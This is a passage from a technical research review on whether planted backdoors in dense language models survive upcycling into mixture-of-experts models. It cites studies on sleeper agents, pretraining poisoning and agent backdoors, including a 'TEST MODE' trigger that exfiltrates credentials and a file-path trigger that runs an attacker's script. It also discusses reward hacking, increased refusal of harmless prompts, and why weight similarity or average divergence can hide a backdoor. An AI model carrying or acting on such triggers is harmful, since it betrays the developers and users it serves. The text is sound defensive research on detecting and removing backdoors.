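| MoE-LLaVA-Phi, TextVQA | 50.8 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| MoE-LLaVA-StableLM, TextVQA | 50.2 | 50.0 | 47.4 |
| MoE-LLaVA-Qwen, TextVQA | 48.1 | 47.5 | 42.7 |
| Coder-MoE, HumanEval | 64.6 | 58.5 | 0.0 |

The paper reports no significant degradation in the image models even at 99%. That is a fair description of the version built from Phi-2, but the one built from Qwen lost more than five points on TextVQA.

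The deletion method may have caused Coder-MoE's fall to zero. This explanation is at least as likely as the alternative, that all of the model's programming ability was in the small changes made by fine-tuning. After deleting 99% of the numbers in the difference between the experts and the parent, the researchers multiplied the rest by 100. This made the overall difference about ten times as large as the original, so the experts ended up much further from the parent than training had taken them. Testing what the parent's layers can do alone would require removing the differences completely.

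Coder-MoE seems to depend heavily on its shared expert. When Huang and colleagues stored the routed experts' differences with 2 bits per number instead of 16, the model's performance did not suffer. When they also did this to the shared expert, the model's HumanEval score fell from 64.6 to 6.0. Every token passes through the shared expert, so it probably absorbed much of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

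They also trained a version of Coder-MoE in which the routed experts shared one trainable layer, and each added only a small difference to it. In the most restricted case, each difference was a rank-one matrix, the product of a single column and a single row. Such a matrix can change every weight in the layer, but only in one fixed pattern. This model averaged 60.2 across four programming tests, the same as ordinary upcycling. With rank-four differences, the average was 60.9. It fell to 59.3 when the researchers froze the shared layer at the parent's values.

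Fine-tuning on this scale therefore required only very small differences between the routed experts, which did not need to move far from the parent. This makes it seem less likely that a short fine-tuning run would confine an inherited behaviour to some of the experts, although even a rank-one difference can in principle remove a behaviour from one expert.

### Differences at the start and changes in output

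*SPRI* fine-tuned upcycled versions of Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, a speech-recognition model, to translate English speech into 15 languages. Seven of the 28 layers in the model's language decoder became MoE layers, each with eight routed experts, two active per token. Every version also had a shared expert that started as an exact copy of the parent's layer.

The researchers measured the diversity of a layer's routed experts as 1 minus the average cosine similarity across all 28 pairs. They did this before training and only for the down-projection, the matrix that turns neuron activations into the layer's output. The metric therefore describes the initialisation recipe, not how far the experts specialised afterwards.

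To compare outputs, they gave the dense parent and the upcycled model the same text and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions for each next token. With the parent as the reference, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where *p(v)* is the probability that the parent gives to token *v* and *q(v)* is the upcycled model's probability for the same token. Identical predictions give zero. BLEU, in the last column below, scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation.

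| How the routed experts started | Diversity | KL from the parent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copies | 0.01% | 1.64 | 17.19 |
| Copies with added noise | 2% | 1.64 | 18.36 |
| *Drop-Upcycling* | 99.99% | 4.93 | 18.85 |
| *SPRI* | 88.02% | 0.12 | 22.24 |

A KL divergence of 1.64 is large. It means the upcycled model gives the tokens the parent favours roughly a fifth of the probability the parent gives them. At 4.93 the share is less than 1%, and at 0.12 it is about 89%.

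The layer design could easily cause a large divergence before any training, so the KL of 1.64 for plain copies should not be read as a measure of how far the experts had drifted. The layer adds the shared expert's output to the weighted sum of the routed experts' outputs, whose gate weights add up to one. If all the experts are copies of the parent's layer, the total is twice the parent's output. This doubling happens in seven layers. The noisy copies have the same KL, as expected if the doubling were the main cause.

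The table also has only one KL value per recipe and doesn't give the training step. The fully fine-tuned dense model has a KL of zero in the same comparison, although fine-tuning must have changed its predictions, so the values may not all come from the same point in training. The description of the test set is confusing because it mentions both 1,000 examples and ten batches of one example each.

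The *Drop-Upcycling* diversity figure of 99.99% is odd for a different reason. Redrawing half of the neurons independently in each expert still leaves two experts with about a quarter of the original neurons in common, so diversity should be about 75%. The higher figure would mean that this version kept almost none of the parent's down-projection, or that the researchers calculated the metric differently. The result may not apply to the recipe as its developers use it.

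SPRI's 88% is also easy to misread, because a model can have very diverse experts and still behave much like its parent. SPRI builds each routed expert's down-projection from one part of the parent's matrix and scales its weights down to 0.1% of the parent's size. The routed experts point in very different directions but contribute almost nothing at the start, so the shared expert produces nearly all of the layer's output.

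More diversity did not reliably improve the model. In the main comparison, the recipes that altered the copies beat plain copying, but only SPRI's beat the fully fine-tuned dense model, which scored 19.66 BLEU. In a follow-up test, the researchers kept SPRI's architecture and two-stage training schedule and changed only the starting values of the down-projections. Plain copies scored 19.64, noisy copies 19.59 and partially redrawn copies 18.94, compared with 22.24 for SPRI's own starting values.

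Translation scores are also weak evidence of inheritance. The *Drop-Upcycling* version scored within a point of the fine-tuned dense model, even though its KL was by far the highest. It learned to translate from the training data, so it could regain that ability whether or not the original mechanism survived. Good scores after training are therefore not evidence that the rest of the parent's behaviour has returned.

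### Loss curves from longer training

Studies with more training have mostly measured loss rather than weights. Liew and colleagues' scaling formula predicts that a model improves more slowly after upcycling when its dense parent has trained for longer.

The effect is modest in the fit that covers all their model sizes. If the logarithm in the formula is natural, the exponent on the number of tokens after upcycling is about 0.068 for a parent trained on 1 billion tokens and 0.062 for one trained on 2 trillion. Ten times as much training after upcycling would then reduce the data-dependent part of the loss by about 14.6% in the first model and 13.4% in the second. The figures for the 2-trillion-token parent are extrapolated well beyond their experiments.

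Komatsuzaki and colleagues found no such dependence in an image model. They upcycled checkpoints from different stages of dense training, trained each for another 200,000 steps, and compared the results with dense models given the same extra training. The advantage of upcycling was fairly consistent across checkpoints. This doesn't strictly conflict with the other result, because they measured the gain over a dense model rather than how quickly the loss falls.

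The OLMo-1B test is the longest of these runs, and its parent had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. A comparable MoE model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens and began to pull ahead at around 600 billion. It therefore caught up after a quarter of the parent's training, whereas the T5 model that Komatsuzaki and colleagues trained from scratch needed about 120% of the T5 parent's training. As with the scaling-law results, the reason may be that copies of a heavily trained layer have trouble diversifying. The two tests also used different architectures and routing methods, and some settings inherited from OLMo-1B made training less stable.

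Slow improvement is weak evidence that the experts have stayed close to the parent. Weights can move a long way without reducing the loss much, particularly if the model has many equally good solutions. Komatsuzaki and colleagues suggest that their model trained from scratch improved faster at each step because its experts could diversify from the beginning and because it had a higher learning rate. The learning rate alone could explain part of the gap, however far the experts moved.

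Liew and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate on a small upcycled model with eight experts. With a constant rate of 0.0002, the rate at which the parent's training ended, the loss fell steadily. With their usual schedule for MoE models, which peaks at 0.002, the loss rose at first but ended lower. Developers who want the lowest final loss therefore have a reason to choose that schedule, even though it disturbs the copied weights more.

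Their settings also give a rough estimate of how much weight decay would shrink neurons that ordinary text never uses. The longest run for a parent of 0.1 billion parameters was 17,600 steps. At a peak learning rate of 0.002 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that received no gradient during that run would shrink to about 3% of its original size. In the largest benchmarked model, such a weight would keep about a quarter of its size after 37 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.0004. A neuron's effect would shrink even more, because it depends on three sets of weights in this architecture.

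In practice, almost all neurons would get some gradient. But if a backdoor did fade in this way, the loss on ordinary text would not show it.

Adding noise has not clearly helped in longer runs. Liew and colleagues saw no advantage in preliminary experiments with noisy or partly altered copies, and they cite several teams with similar results, including Komatsuzaki and colleagues. Noise also failed to help in the OLMo-1B experiments. But in the main comparison in *SPRI*, noisy copies did better than plain ones after a short fine-tuning run. None of these results shows whether noise changed what the experts eventually specialised in. Two models could reach the same loss with very different specialisation among their experts, and an inherited behaviour could be confined in one and persist in the other.

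### A small change in weights can remove a behaviour

The similarity of 0.999 in MoE-LLaVA-Phi does not guarantee that every expert can still do everything the parent could. In a layer with 10,000 neurons of equal size, for example, ten neurons might produce a planted response. If training set those ten neurons' weights to zero, the response would be gone, but the similarity to the parent's layer would still be 0.9995.

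The same is possible if the response depends on the whole layer. Suppose the trigger produces the neuron activations *h<sub>t</sub>*, and the layer multiplies them by its output matrix *W*<sub>2</sub>. Replacing that matrix with

$$W_2' = W_2\left(I - \frac{h_t h_t^{\top}}{\|h_t\|^2}\right)$$

makes the layer's output on the trigger exactly zero. If another token's activations have no overlap with *h<sub>t</sub>*, its output does not change at all. The similarity between the old and new matrices is

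$$\cos(W_2, W_2') = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\|W_2 h_t\|^2}{\|W_2\|^2\,\|h_t\|^2}}$$

With 10,000 neurons, the similarity is about 0.99995 if the matrix responds to the trigger's activations as strongly as to a random vector of the same length, and still about 0.9992 if it responds four times as strongly.

This is also a rank-one change, the most restricted kind that Huang and colleagues allowed in their compact experts. If training made such a change in four of the eight experts and left the other four unchanged, only those four would have the backdoor, but all eight would look almost identical to the parent.

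Fine-tuning on clean text is unlikely to make such a precise edit, because the text contains no information about the trigger. A 4.5% difference in a random direction would change the layer's output by about 4.5% on most inputs. High similarity after fine-tuning is therefore some evidence that a backdoor in the copied layers persists, but it can't replace a test with the trigger.

### A large change can leave it in place

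Very different weights alone also don't prove that a behaviour has been lost. For example, if the neurons of a feed-forward layer are reordered, with each neuron's input and output weights moved together, the layer computes exactly the same function, but the cosine similarity between its new and original weights could be close to zero. This is an extreme case, because training from a copy would not normally reorder the neurons.

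Partial re-initialisation is a more realistic case. In the earlier example, redrawing half of the neurons in each of eight experts left a one-neuron backdoor in about four of them. All eight experts would have a similarity of about 0.5 to the parent, so the score could not help identify which ones kept the backdoor.

In *SPRI*, all the versions in the main comparison started with a complete copy of the parent's layer in the shared expert, however different their routed experts were. A backdoor could stay in that copy even if training or re-initialisation removed it from all the routed experts. Measuring the diversity of the routed experts would not reveal it.

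### Average divergence and rare triggers

Output divergence is closer to behaviour than weight similarity is, but averaging it over ordinary text hides rare responses. Suppose the parent starts a planted response with a probability of 95% when the trigger is present, and the upcycled model does so with a probability of only 5%. If we count just two possibilities, the response and everything else, the KL divergence at that token is

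$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65$$

If this happens once in a million tokens, it adds about 0.0000027 to the average KL. The lowest KL for any upcycled model in *SPRI* is 0.12, about 45,000 times larger. If the test text never contains the trigger, losing the backdoor adds nothing to the average.

A high average divergence is just as uninformative. Fine-tuning a speech-recognition model to translate will change its predictions on almost every sentence, but the model may still respond to a trigger as its parent did. Comparing the divergence on triggered prompts with the divergence on the same prompts without the trigger would show whether the planted response changed more than the model's other behaviour.

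To learn about individual experts, the experimenter can compare their outputs on the triggered input directly. They would record the vector that reaches a feed-forward layer in the dense parent with the trigger present, *t*, and the matching vector without it, *c*. They would then feed both vectors to each trained expert and calculate

$$r_i = \frac{\big(E_i(t) - E_i(c)\big) \cdot \big(E(t) - E(c)\big)}{\|E(t) - E(c)\|^2}$$

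where *E* is the parent's layer and *E<sub>i</sub>* is the trained expert. A value of 1 means that the trigger still pushes the expert's output as far in the parent's direction as it did before, and 0 means that it no longer pushes it in that direction at all. Every plain copy scores 1 before training. In the earlier invented example, if the experts' outputs had only changed in strength, the four strong experts would score 1 and the four weak ones 0.2, even if all eight had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

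This calculation takes little compute and does not depend on the router. But it uses vectors from the parent, which the trained experts may no longer receive if the attention layers have changed. A high score therefore shows that an expert can still produce its part of the response. To find out whether the whole model still produces the response, the experimenter would need to measure the attack success rate.

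## Experiments that carry a dense model's behaviour into a mixture of experts

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv on 5 December 2026 found no study in which researchers planted a behaviour in a dense parent, copied its feed-forward layers into every expert, trained the new model on clean data, and then tested each expert separately. Such a study could answer much of the question directly. The searches did not cover blogs, forums or news sites, so someone may have run an informal version.

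Fu and Xue (2025) used a similar architecture in *UMM-RM* for a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. They copied the feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned checkpoint into eight identical experts per layer and trained the result on human preference data. One of the eight was a shared expert with a fixed gate weight of 0.75. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which the learning model produces answers that score well without being better. They suspected that single experts might pick up superficial cues, such as the length of an answer, so after training they averaged the eight experts back into one dense layer.

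The merged version of TinyLlama-1.1B was less prone to reward hacking than an ordinary dense reward model, but did not avoid it entirely. However, Fu and Xue measured reward hacking only for whole models, and their parent model had no known flaw for the experts to inherit. Adapting their setup would take little compute, since the models have only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. A researcher could give the parent a bias towards answers containing a certain phrase, train the upcycled model on clean preferences, and then score the same answers with each expert.

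### Copies of one layer with different dispositions

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, upcycled dense chat models to make them safer. To find the layers where harmful and benign prompts were easiest to tell apart, they trained a small classifier at each layer on the vector of the prompt's last token, then chose the three layers with the lowest loss. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct these were layers 13, 17 and 18. They gave each chosen layer four experts, two of them active per token. The original feed-forward layer served as a general expert, and the other three were copies of it that would become safety experts.

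Training had two stages:

1. The copies and the routers trained on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses. The original layer stayed frozen, and the researchers set its router score to minus infinity so that no token could reach it.
2. All the experts stayed frozen while the routers trained on the same harmful prompts and 915 benign ones.

In the second stage, the routers had an extra loss that depended on the label of each prompt:

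$$L_{SG} = -\sum \big[\,y \log p_{\text{safety}} + (1-y)\log p_{\text{general}}\,\big]$$

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, *p*<sub>safety</sub> is the total probability the router assigns to the three safety experts, and *p*<sub>general</sub> is the probability it assigns to the original layer. The loss is low when harmful prompts go to the safety experts and benign prompts go to the original layer.

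The table compares four of the six dense models with their upcycled versions. The safety score is an average over four test sets. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless prompts instead of refusing them, and general ability is an average of tests in knowledge, maths and programming.

| Model | Safety | XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.8 to 92.6 | 93.6 to 94.0 | 60.2 to 60.4 |
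| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.6 to 91.6 | 96.4 to 82.0 | 60.4 to 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 84.9 to 93.8 | 96.8 to 90.8 | 65.3 to 64.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 to 89.8 | 86.4 to 74.4 | 70.7 to 75.3 |

The safety gains are large, but the measure is lenient, because GPT-4o rated each response for harm from 1 to 5 and any rating below 5 counted as safe. Five of the six models also refused more harmless prompts than before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset did worse on Llama, where the safety score reached only 84.3 and general ability fell to 53.1.

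A thousand examples were therefore enough to give copies of one layer a different disposition from the original. This fits the finding of Huang and colleagues that fine-tuned experts can work with very small differences in weights. The result is not evidence that copies separate by themselves, because the researchers kept the original layer out of the first stage and then gave the routers the correct answer for every prompt. Plain upcycling does neither. The researchers also trained a version with the same kind of experts in a single stage, which scored 86.8 for safety on Llama, but that score is for the whole model.

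Sun and colleagues came close to testing the experts. Their "safety temperature", a setting from 0 to 1, adds a bias to the router scores, towards the original layer at low values and towards the safety experts at high values. It works like a milder form of forced routing, applied to the safety experts as a group. Safety scores rose with the setting while general ability stayed about the same, so the difference in disposition seems to be in the experts. The routers also sent harmful requests to the safety experts more often than questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam. But exam questions differ from harmful requests in both format and content, so the routers could have been responding partly to the format.

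The choice of layers mattered too. Upcycling layers 8 to 10 of Llama instead gave a safety score of 76.0 rather than 90.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals. Someone who looks for an inherited disposition in only a few layers could easily pick the wrong ones.

A backdoor in the dense parent would probably survive this procedure. The new model keeps the original feed-forward layer, the attention layers and all the other blocks unchanged. Whenever the routers sent a prompt containing the trigger entirely to the original experts, the model would compute exactly what its parent did.

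### Skills from several dense parents

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, built an MoE model from several dense models with different skills. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B separately, one on maths, one on code and one on Wikipedia. The maths and code copies each trained on more than 200 billion extra tokens, and the Wikipedia copy on 42 billion. The researchers then combined these with the original Llama. In each block, the four models' feed-forward layers became four experts, with two active per token, and the researchers averaged the attention layers and all the other parts. The combined model trained on another 80 billion tokens from all the data sources.

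The researchers tested the dense models before combining them, so we can work out how much skill remained. Each figure below is an average of two tests. The last column shows a plainly upcycled model with four identical copies of Llama-2 7B, trained on the same data.

| Skill | Llama-2 7B | Specialised parent | Combined model | Plain copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.6 | 29.2 | 27.4 | 28.1 |
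| Code | 16.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| General knowledge | 37.4 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 34.0 |

The combined model's gains over Llama were about nine-tenths as large as those of the maths and code parents, and it scored slightly higher than the Wikipedia parent on general knowledge. But the plain copies matched it in maths and code, even though their parent had none of the specialised training. As with the translation scores in *SPRI*, good scores after training are not evidence of inheritance.

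A shorter run of 10 billion tokens provides better evidence. Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts and trained only the routers, the averaged attention layers and the other shared parts. The model averaged 34.7 on five tests, compared with 34.6 when the experts were trained too. Frozen experts cannot relearn anything, so whatever they contributed came from the parents.

The same run also shows that a whole-model score can reveal little about an individual expert. The frozen code expert had exactly the feed-forward weights of the code parent, but the model scored 18.3 on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with the parent's 31.7. Without a load-balancing loss, the routers used the maths expert heavily and the code expert very little. With load balancing and trainable experts, the score was 27.4. Averaging the attention layers may account for some of the gap between the frozen-expert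 model and the parent, but much of the missing skill was probably still in the code expert.

After combining the models, Sukhbaatar and colleagues mainly scored the whole model and recorded which experts its routers chose. They don't report a skill test for each expert in their main experiments. Such a test might give surprising results, because on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the routers chose the code expert and the original Llama expert more often than the maths expert. They used the maths expert more on the harder MATH problems.

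In another variant, the researchers cut each parent's feed-forward layer into parts and built every expert from one part of each parent. The average score fell from 34.7 to 22.2. With two of four experts active, a token passes through only about half of each parent's neurons. He and colleagues had the same problem when they cut a layer into shards.

### Earlier checkpoints and untrained mixtures

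Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Upcycling Instruction Tuning from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts via Parameter Merging*, fine-tuned a dense model to follow instructions and saved checkpoints along the way. Different checkpoints were best at different things. For example, the one from a quarter of the way through the first epoch (one pass over the data) did best on MMLU, while the one from epoch 2 did best on a test of common sense. Their method, UpIT, turns these checkpoints into experts and can create more by merging the two that differ most. It then prepares the routers with about 1% of the data and trains the whole model on the original dataset.

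The four-expert version of UpIT built from Sheared Llama 2.7B averaged 38.9 on nine tests, compared with 31.3 for the fine-tuned dense model and 37.6 for the better of two plainly upcycled models. These scores are for whole models, and the checkpoints were scored individually only before they became experts, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of each checkpoint's particular strength survived.

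In UpIT, the effect of a backdoor on the experts would depend on when it was introduced. If the pretrained model already had the backdoor, all the experts would probably have it too, because every checkpoint starts from that model. If the backdoor came from poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, early checkpoints might have only a weak version, so some experts would start out cleaner than others. This difference might not last, because the final stage uses the same data and would teach the backdoor again.

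Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, avoid the problem of relearning altogether. Their method, DUME, combines separately trained dense models without any further training. As in Branch-Train-MiX, the feed-forward layers become experts and the remaining parts are averages. The routers come from ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear predictor with a formula:

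$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Each row of *X* is one token's input vector to the layer, *Y* records each token's domain, and *λ* keeps the router's weights small. The resulting router predicts each token's domain and sends the token only to the matching expert.

In a setting with separate tasks for coding, maths, multilingual understanding and instruction following, the assembled model averaged 104% of the matching dense parent's performance. This average can hide a loss in one domain, and it describes the whole model rather than its individual experts. It is still stronger evidence that skills survived than the final scores of Branch-Train-MiX, because the assembled model could not have relearned them after assembly, so they must have come from the parents.

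### Removing one expert

A single expert has been tested in a related design. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data. They began with a dense model trained on 1 trillion tokens of public text. For each private dataset, they copied the model's feed-forward layers and trained the copy for 50 billion tokens alongside the frozen original, keeping the attention layers frozen too. They then combined the original and seven trained copies as eight experts, with four active per token.

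When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. So copies of the same layers can become different enough for a skill to depend largely on one of them. But the researchers had trained each copy on its own kind of text. In ordinary upcycling, a router with random initial weights divides mixed text between the experts, so there is much less reason to expect a skill to depend on one expert. Removing an expert also tests only whether the model needs it, so if several experts had the same planted response, removing any one of them might have no visible effect.

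Training the copies alongside the frozen original was important. A smaller version with four experts scored 51.5 on maths tests when the experts had trained this way, and 19.3 when they had trained without the original. An expert trained alone can have a skill that the combined model cannot use.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the model would reproduce its training documents, which is a little like testing for a backdoor. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths data and checked whether any of ten continuations came very close to the original. The public model reproduced 0.1% of the documents this way, a dense model trained on the maths data 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with its maths expert 0.7%. By contrast, the full model scored 48.5 on the maths tests, fairly close to the dense maths model's 53.1, while the public model scored 8.2.

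This could mean that mixing experts weakens exact, rarely used responses more than it weakens general skills, which would matter for backdoors. But the FlexOlmo expert may have memorised less to begin with, because training updated only its feed-forward layers and its part of the router, while the dense maths model had all its parameters updated, including attention.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, went further and tried to move knowledge from one set of experts to another. They started with finished MoE models rather than dense ones. In each layer, they found the experts that processed hazardous text, such as material on biological weapons, much more often than general text. They added copies of these experts and trained them so that hazardous text updated only the copies and general text updated only the originals. They used additional losses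 to steer hazardous text towards the copies, and finally deleted the copies.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deletion lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. But some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts, and some was in parts of the model that the training never updated, so the researchers added a separate step to clean up the remainder. They had also scaled down the original versions of the copied experts before training. They explain that those experts would otherwise have competed with their copies for the same text, and the separation would have needed far more training. If confinement takes this much effort when researchers are aiming for it, complete confinement seems unlikely to happen by accident, though partial confinement is easier to imagine.

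### One harmful parent among several

Developers who combine dense models from different sources may include an unsafe one. Kim, Na and colleagues studied this case in *MOEVIL*, a paper presented at a security conference in 2025. When one parent had been through ordinary harmful training and the others were safe, the combined model stayed largely safe. Its routers did not always select the harmful expert, and when they did, the model mixed that expert's output with a safe expert's. Kim and colleagues call this dilution, and they also found that a deliberate attacker could overcome it, so it is not a dependable safeguard.

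They also tested a low-compute remedy, safety training that updates only the combined model's routers. This reduced the danger without removing it, particularly when several experts were harmful. They conclude that safety training should update the experts as well.

It would be a mistake to expect the same dilution in a plainly upcycled model. Suppose that the safe experts in a layer all compute *E*<sub>safe</sub>, the harmful ones compute *E*<sub>harm</sub>, and the gate weights add up to one. The layer's output is then

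$$y(x) = E_{\text{safe}}(x) + G(x)\,\big(E_{\text{harm}}(x) - E_{\text{safe}}(x)\big)$$

where *G(x)* is the total gate weight of the harmful experts that the router has chosen. With one harmful expert out of four and two chosen at random with equal weights, *G* is one half for half of the tokens and zero for the rest, or a quarter on average. If all the experts are copies of one harmful parent, *G* is always 1.

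In the earlier invented example, the layer added 6 to the logit and the planted response appeared 95% of the time. If only one of four experts added 6, half of the possible pairs of experts would add 3 and the other half would add nothing, so the response would appear about 27% of the time. If 16 layers contributed equally to the effect, the response would appear about 18% of the time. In a freshly upcycled model with a single parent, it would still appear 95% of the time, however many experts there were.

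Dilution also affects the attention layers when developers average them, as in Branch-Train-MiX and DUME. Take four parents that all started from the same seed model *θ*<sub>0</sub>, and let Δ<sub>d</sub> be what training changed in parent *d*. The average is

$$\bar{\theta} = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3 + \Delta_4)$$

A change that only one parent has therefore shrinks to a quarter of its size. Sparse upcycling copies one parent's attention layers in full, so changes in those layers keep their full size.

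Training only the routers would be even less useful with a single parent, because right after plain copying every choice of experts gives the same output, so no router could avoid the harmful behaviour. UpSafe's second stage could work only because the first stage had already made some experts safer than the original.

Further training could eventually produce cleaner experts in a plainly upcycled model, and these could then begin to dilute the behaviour. Until then, removing experts wouldn't help either, because all eight new experts come from one parent and deleting seven would still leave a complete copy of the behaviour. In a model built from four parents, a developer who discovers that one was harmful can delete its expert and recalculate the average of the other parts without it.

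## Whether backdoors in dense models survive further training

Whether an upcycled model develops clean experts depends on how easily clean training removes a planted behaviour. Researchers have studied this removal mostly in models whose architecture stays the same, and their results vary widely.

Much of this work starts from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger was present, for example by writing vulnerable code, and then tried to train the behaviour away. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and even adversarial training, which provokes the unsafe behaviour to penalise it. In some cases, adversarial training only taught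 the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

Later experiments have shown that some backdoors survive a whole training pipeline, while others disappear after training on a modest amount of clean data. Two studies from October 2026 give the most detailed figures.

### A backdoor in software agents

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three programming models and then trained them as an unsuspecting developer would. Two, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, are dense. The third, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, is an MoE model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The researchers planted the backdoor in the finished MoE model, so its experts did not inherit it from a dense parent.

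The trigger was a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE". The planted response was a command that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker's server. The researchers taught it with 2,345 pairs of examples, each showing the same situation with and without the trigger. Clean training then had two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 records of agents successfully completing software tasks. The model made 3,000 updates on eight records each, so it saw each record about five times.
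2. Reinforcement learning used 1,600 other software tasks and rewarded the model for solving them. It lasted 150 steps.

The researchers measured the ASR on 100 triggered prompts after each stage:

| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

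Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had almost no further effect. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the session, the 30B model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This difference of six prompts could easily be chance.

The reinforcement learning was also very light, with a peak learning rate one hundredth of that used in fine-tuning and one twentieth as many updates. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general leaves backdoors intact.

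The survival rates depend heavily on the details of the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the tasks differently and allowed some overlap between the datasets, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 49% for the 3B model and 40% for the 7B model.

Zhan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the 7B model for longer. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. They then trained two copies of a model saved near the end of that run. One continued on the old records for 800 updates, and its ASR stayed at 16%. The other trained for 3,100 updates on 4,871 unseen records, and its ASR fell to 2%. New data may therefore remove a backdoor better than repetition does, but the comparison is confounded because the second copy trained for longer and its records were of failed attempts.

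### Two properties linked with survival

To explain the differences, the researchers estimated what one step of clean training does to the backdoor:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{clean}}$$

Here *L*<sub>bd</sub> is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily gives the planted response to the trigger. *G*<sub>bd</sub> is the gradient of that loss, *G*<sub>clean</sub> is the gradient of the loss on clean data, *η* is the learning rate, and *θ* and *θ*′ are the model's parameters before and after the step. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions and weakens it if they point in opposite directions.

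This suggests that survival depends on how strong the backdoor is before clean training and how compatible it is with the clean gradient. The researchers tested both by making variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with about the same compatibility, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Higher compatibility also usually, but not always, went with a higher ASR. The researchers could not fully separate the two properties, and the formula covers only a single small step.

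Compatibility was negative in all three models in the table, so clean training worked against the backdoor. This fits the earlier argument about resemblance between clean tokens and the triggered input. The clean data consisted of ordinary agent sessions, and a triggered prompt was the same kind of session with one extra comment.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

A dense parent could also pick up a backdoor from poisoned web pages in its pretraining data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. When they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of four attacks measurably survived both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An attack that made the model produce gibberish survived even at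 0.001%.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues extended this to agents that run commands on a computer. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. The planted response was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The trigger was a rare string of symbols in one version of the backdoor and any file path containing the word "anthropic" in another.

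All later training was clean. It began with five passes over about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, roughly half of them about terminal commands and programming. It continued with DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

The table gives the share of responses that contained the planted command, averaged over three training runs. It covers only the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

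| Model | File path, after fine-tuning | File path, after reinforcement learning | Rare string, after fine-tuning | Rare string, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 14.1% | 10.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 48.7% | 50.9% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figures are higher because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 responses contains the command. By that measure, the final ASR in order of model size was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the file-path trigger, and 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% for the rare string. The first measure is closer to the ASR in the rest of this report.

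The learning rate for reinforcement learning was half the peak rate for fine-tuning, so these results are better evidence than Zhan and colleagues' that a backdoor can survive reinforcement learning.

The ASR rose with model size, but runs varied widely. For the 1.7B model with the file-path trigger, the final 32-response ASR ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, so the effect of size is confounded with the effect of training smaller models on more tokens per parameter.

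Clean fine-tuning made the file-path backdoor more visible in the 4B model. Before fine-tuning, only 3.8% of responses contained the command, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive their tasks. Similarly, a test of an upcycled base model might find almost nothing, and the backdoor could then appear once the developer trained the model to follow instructions.

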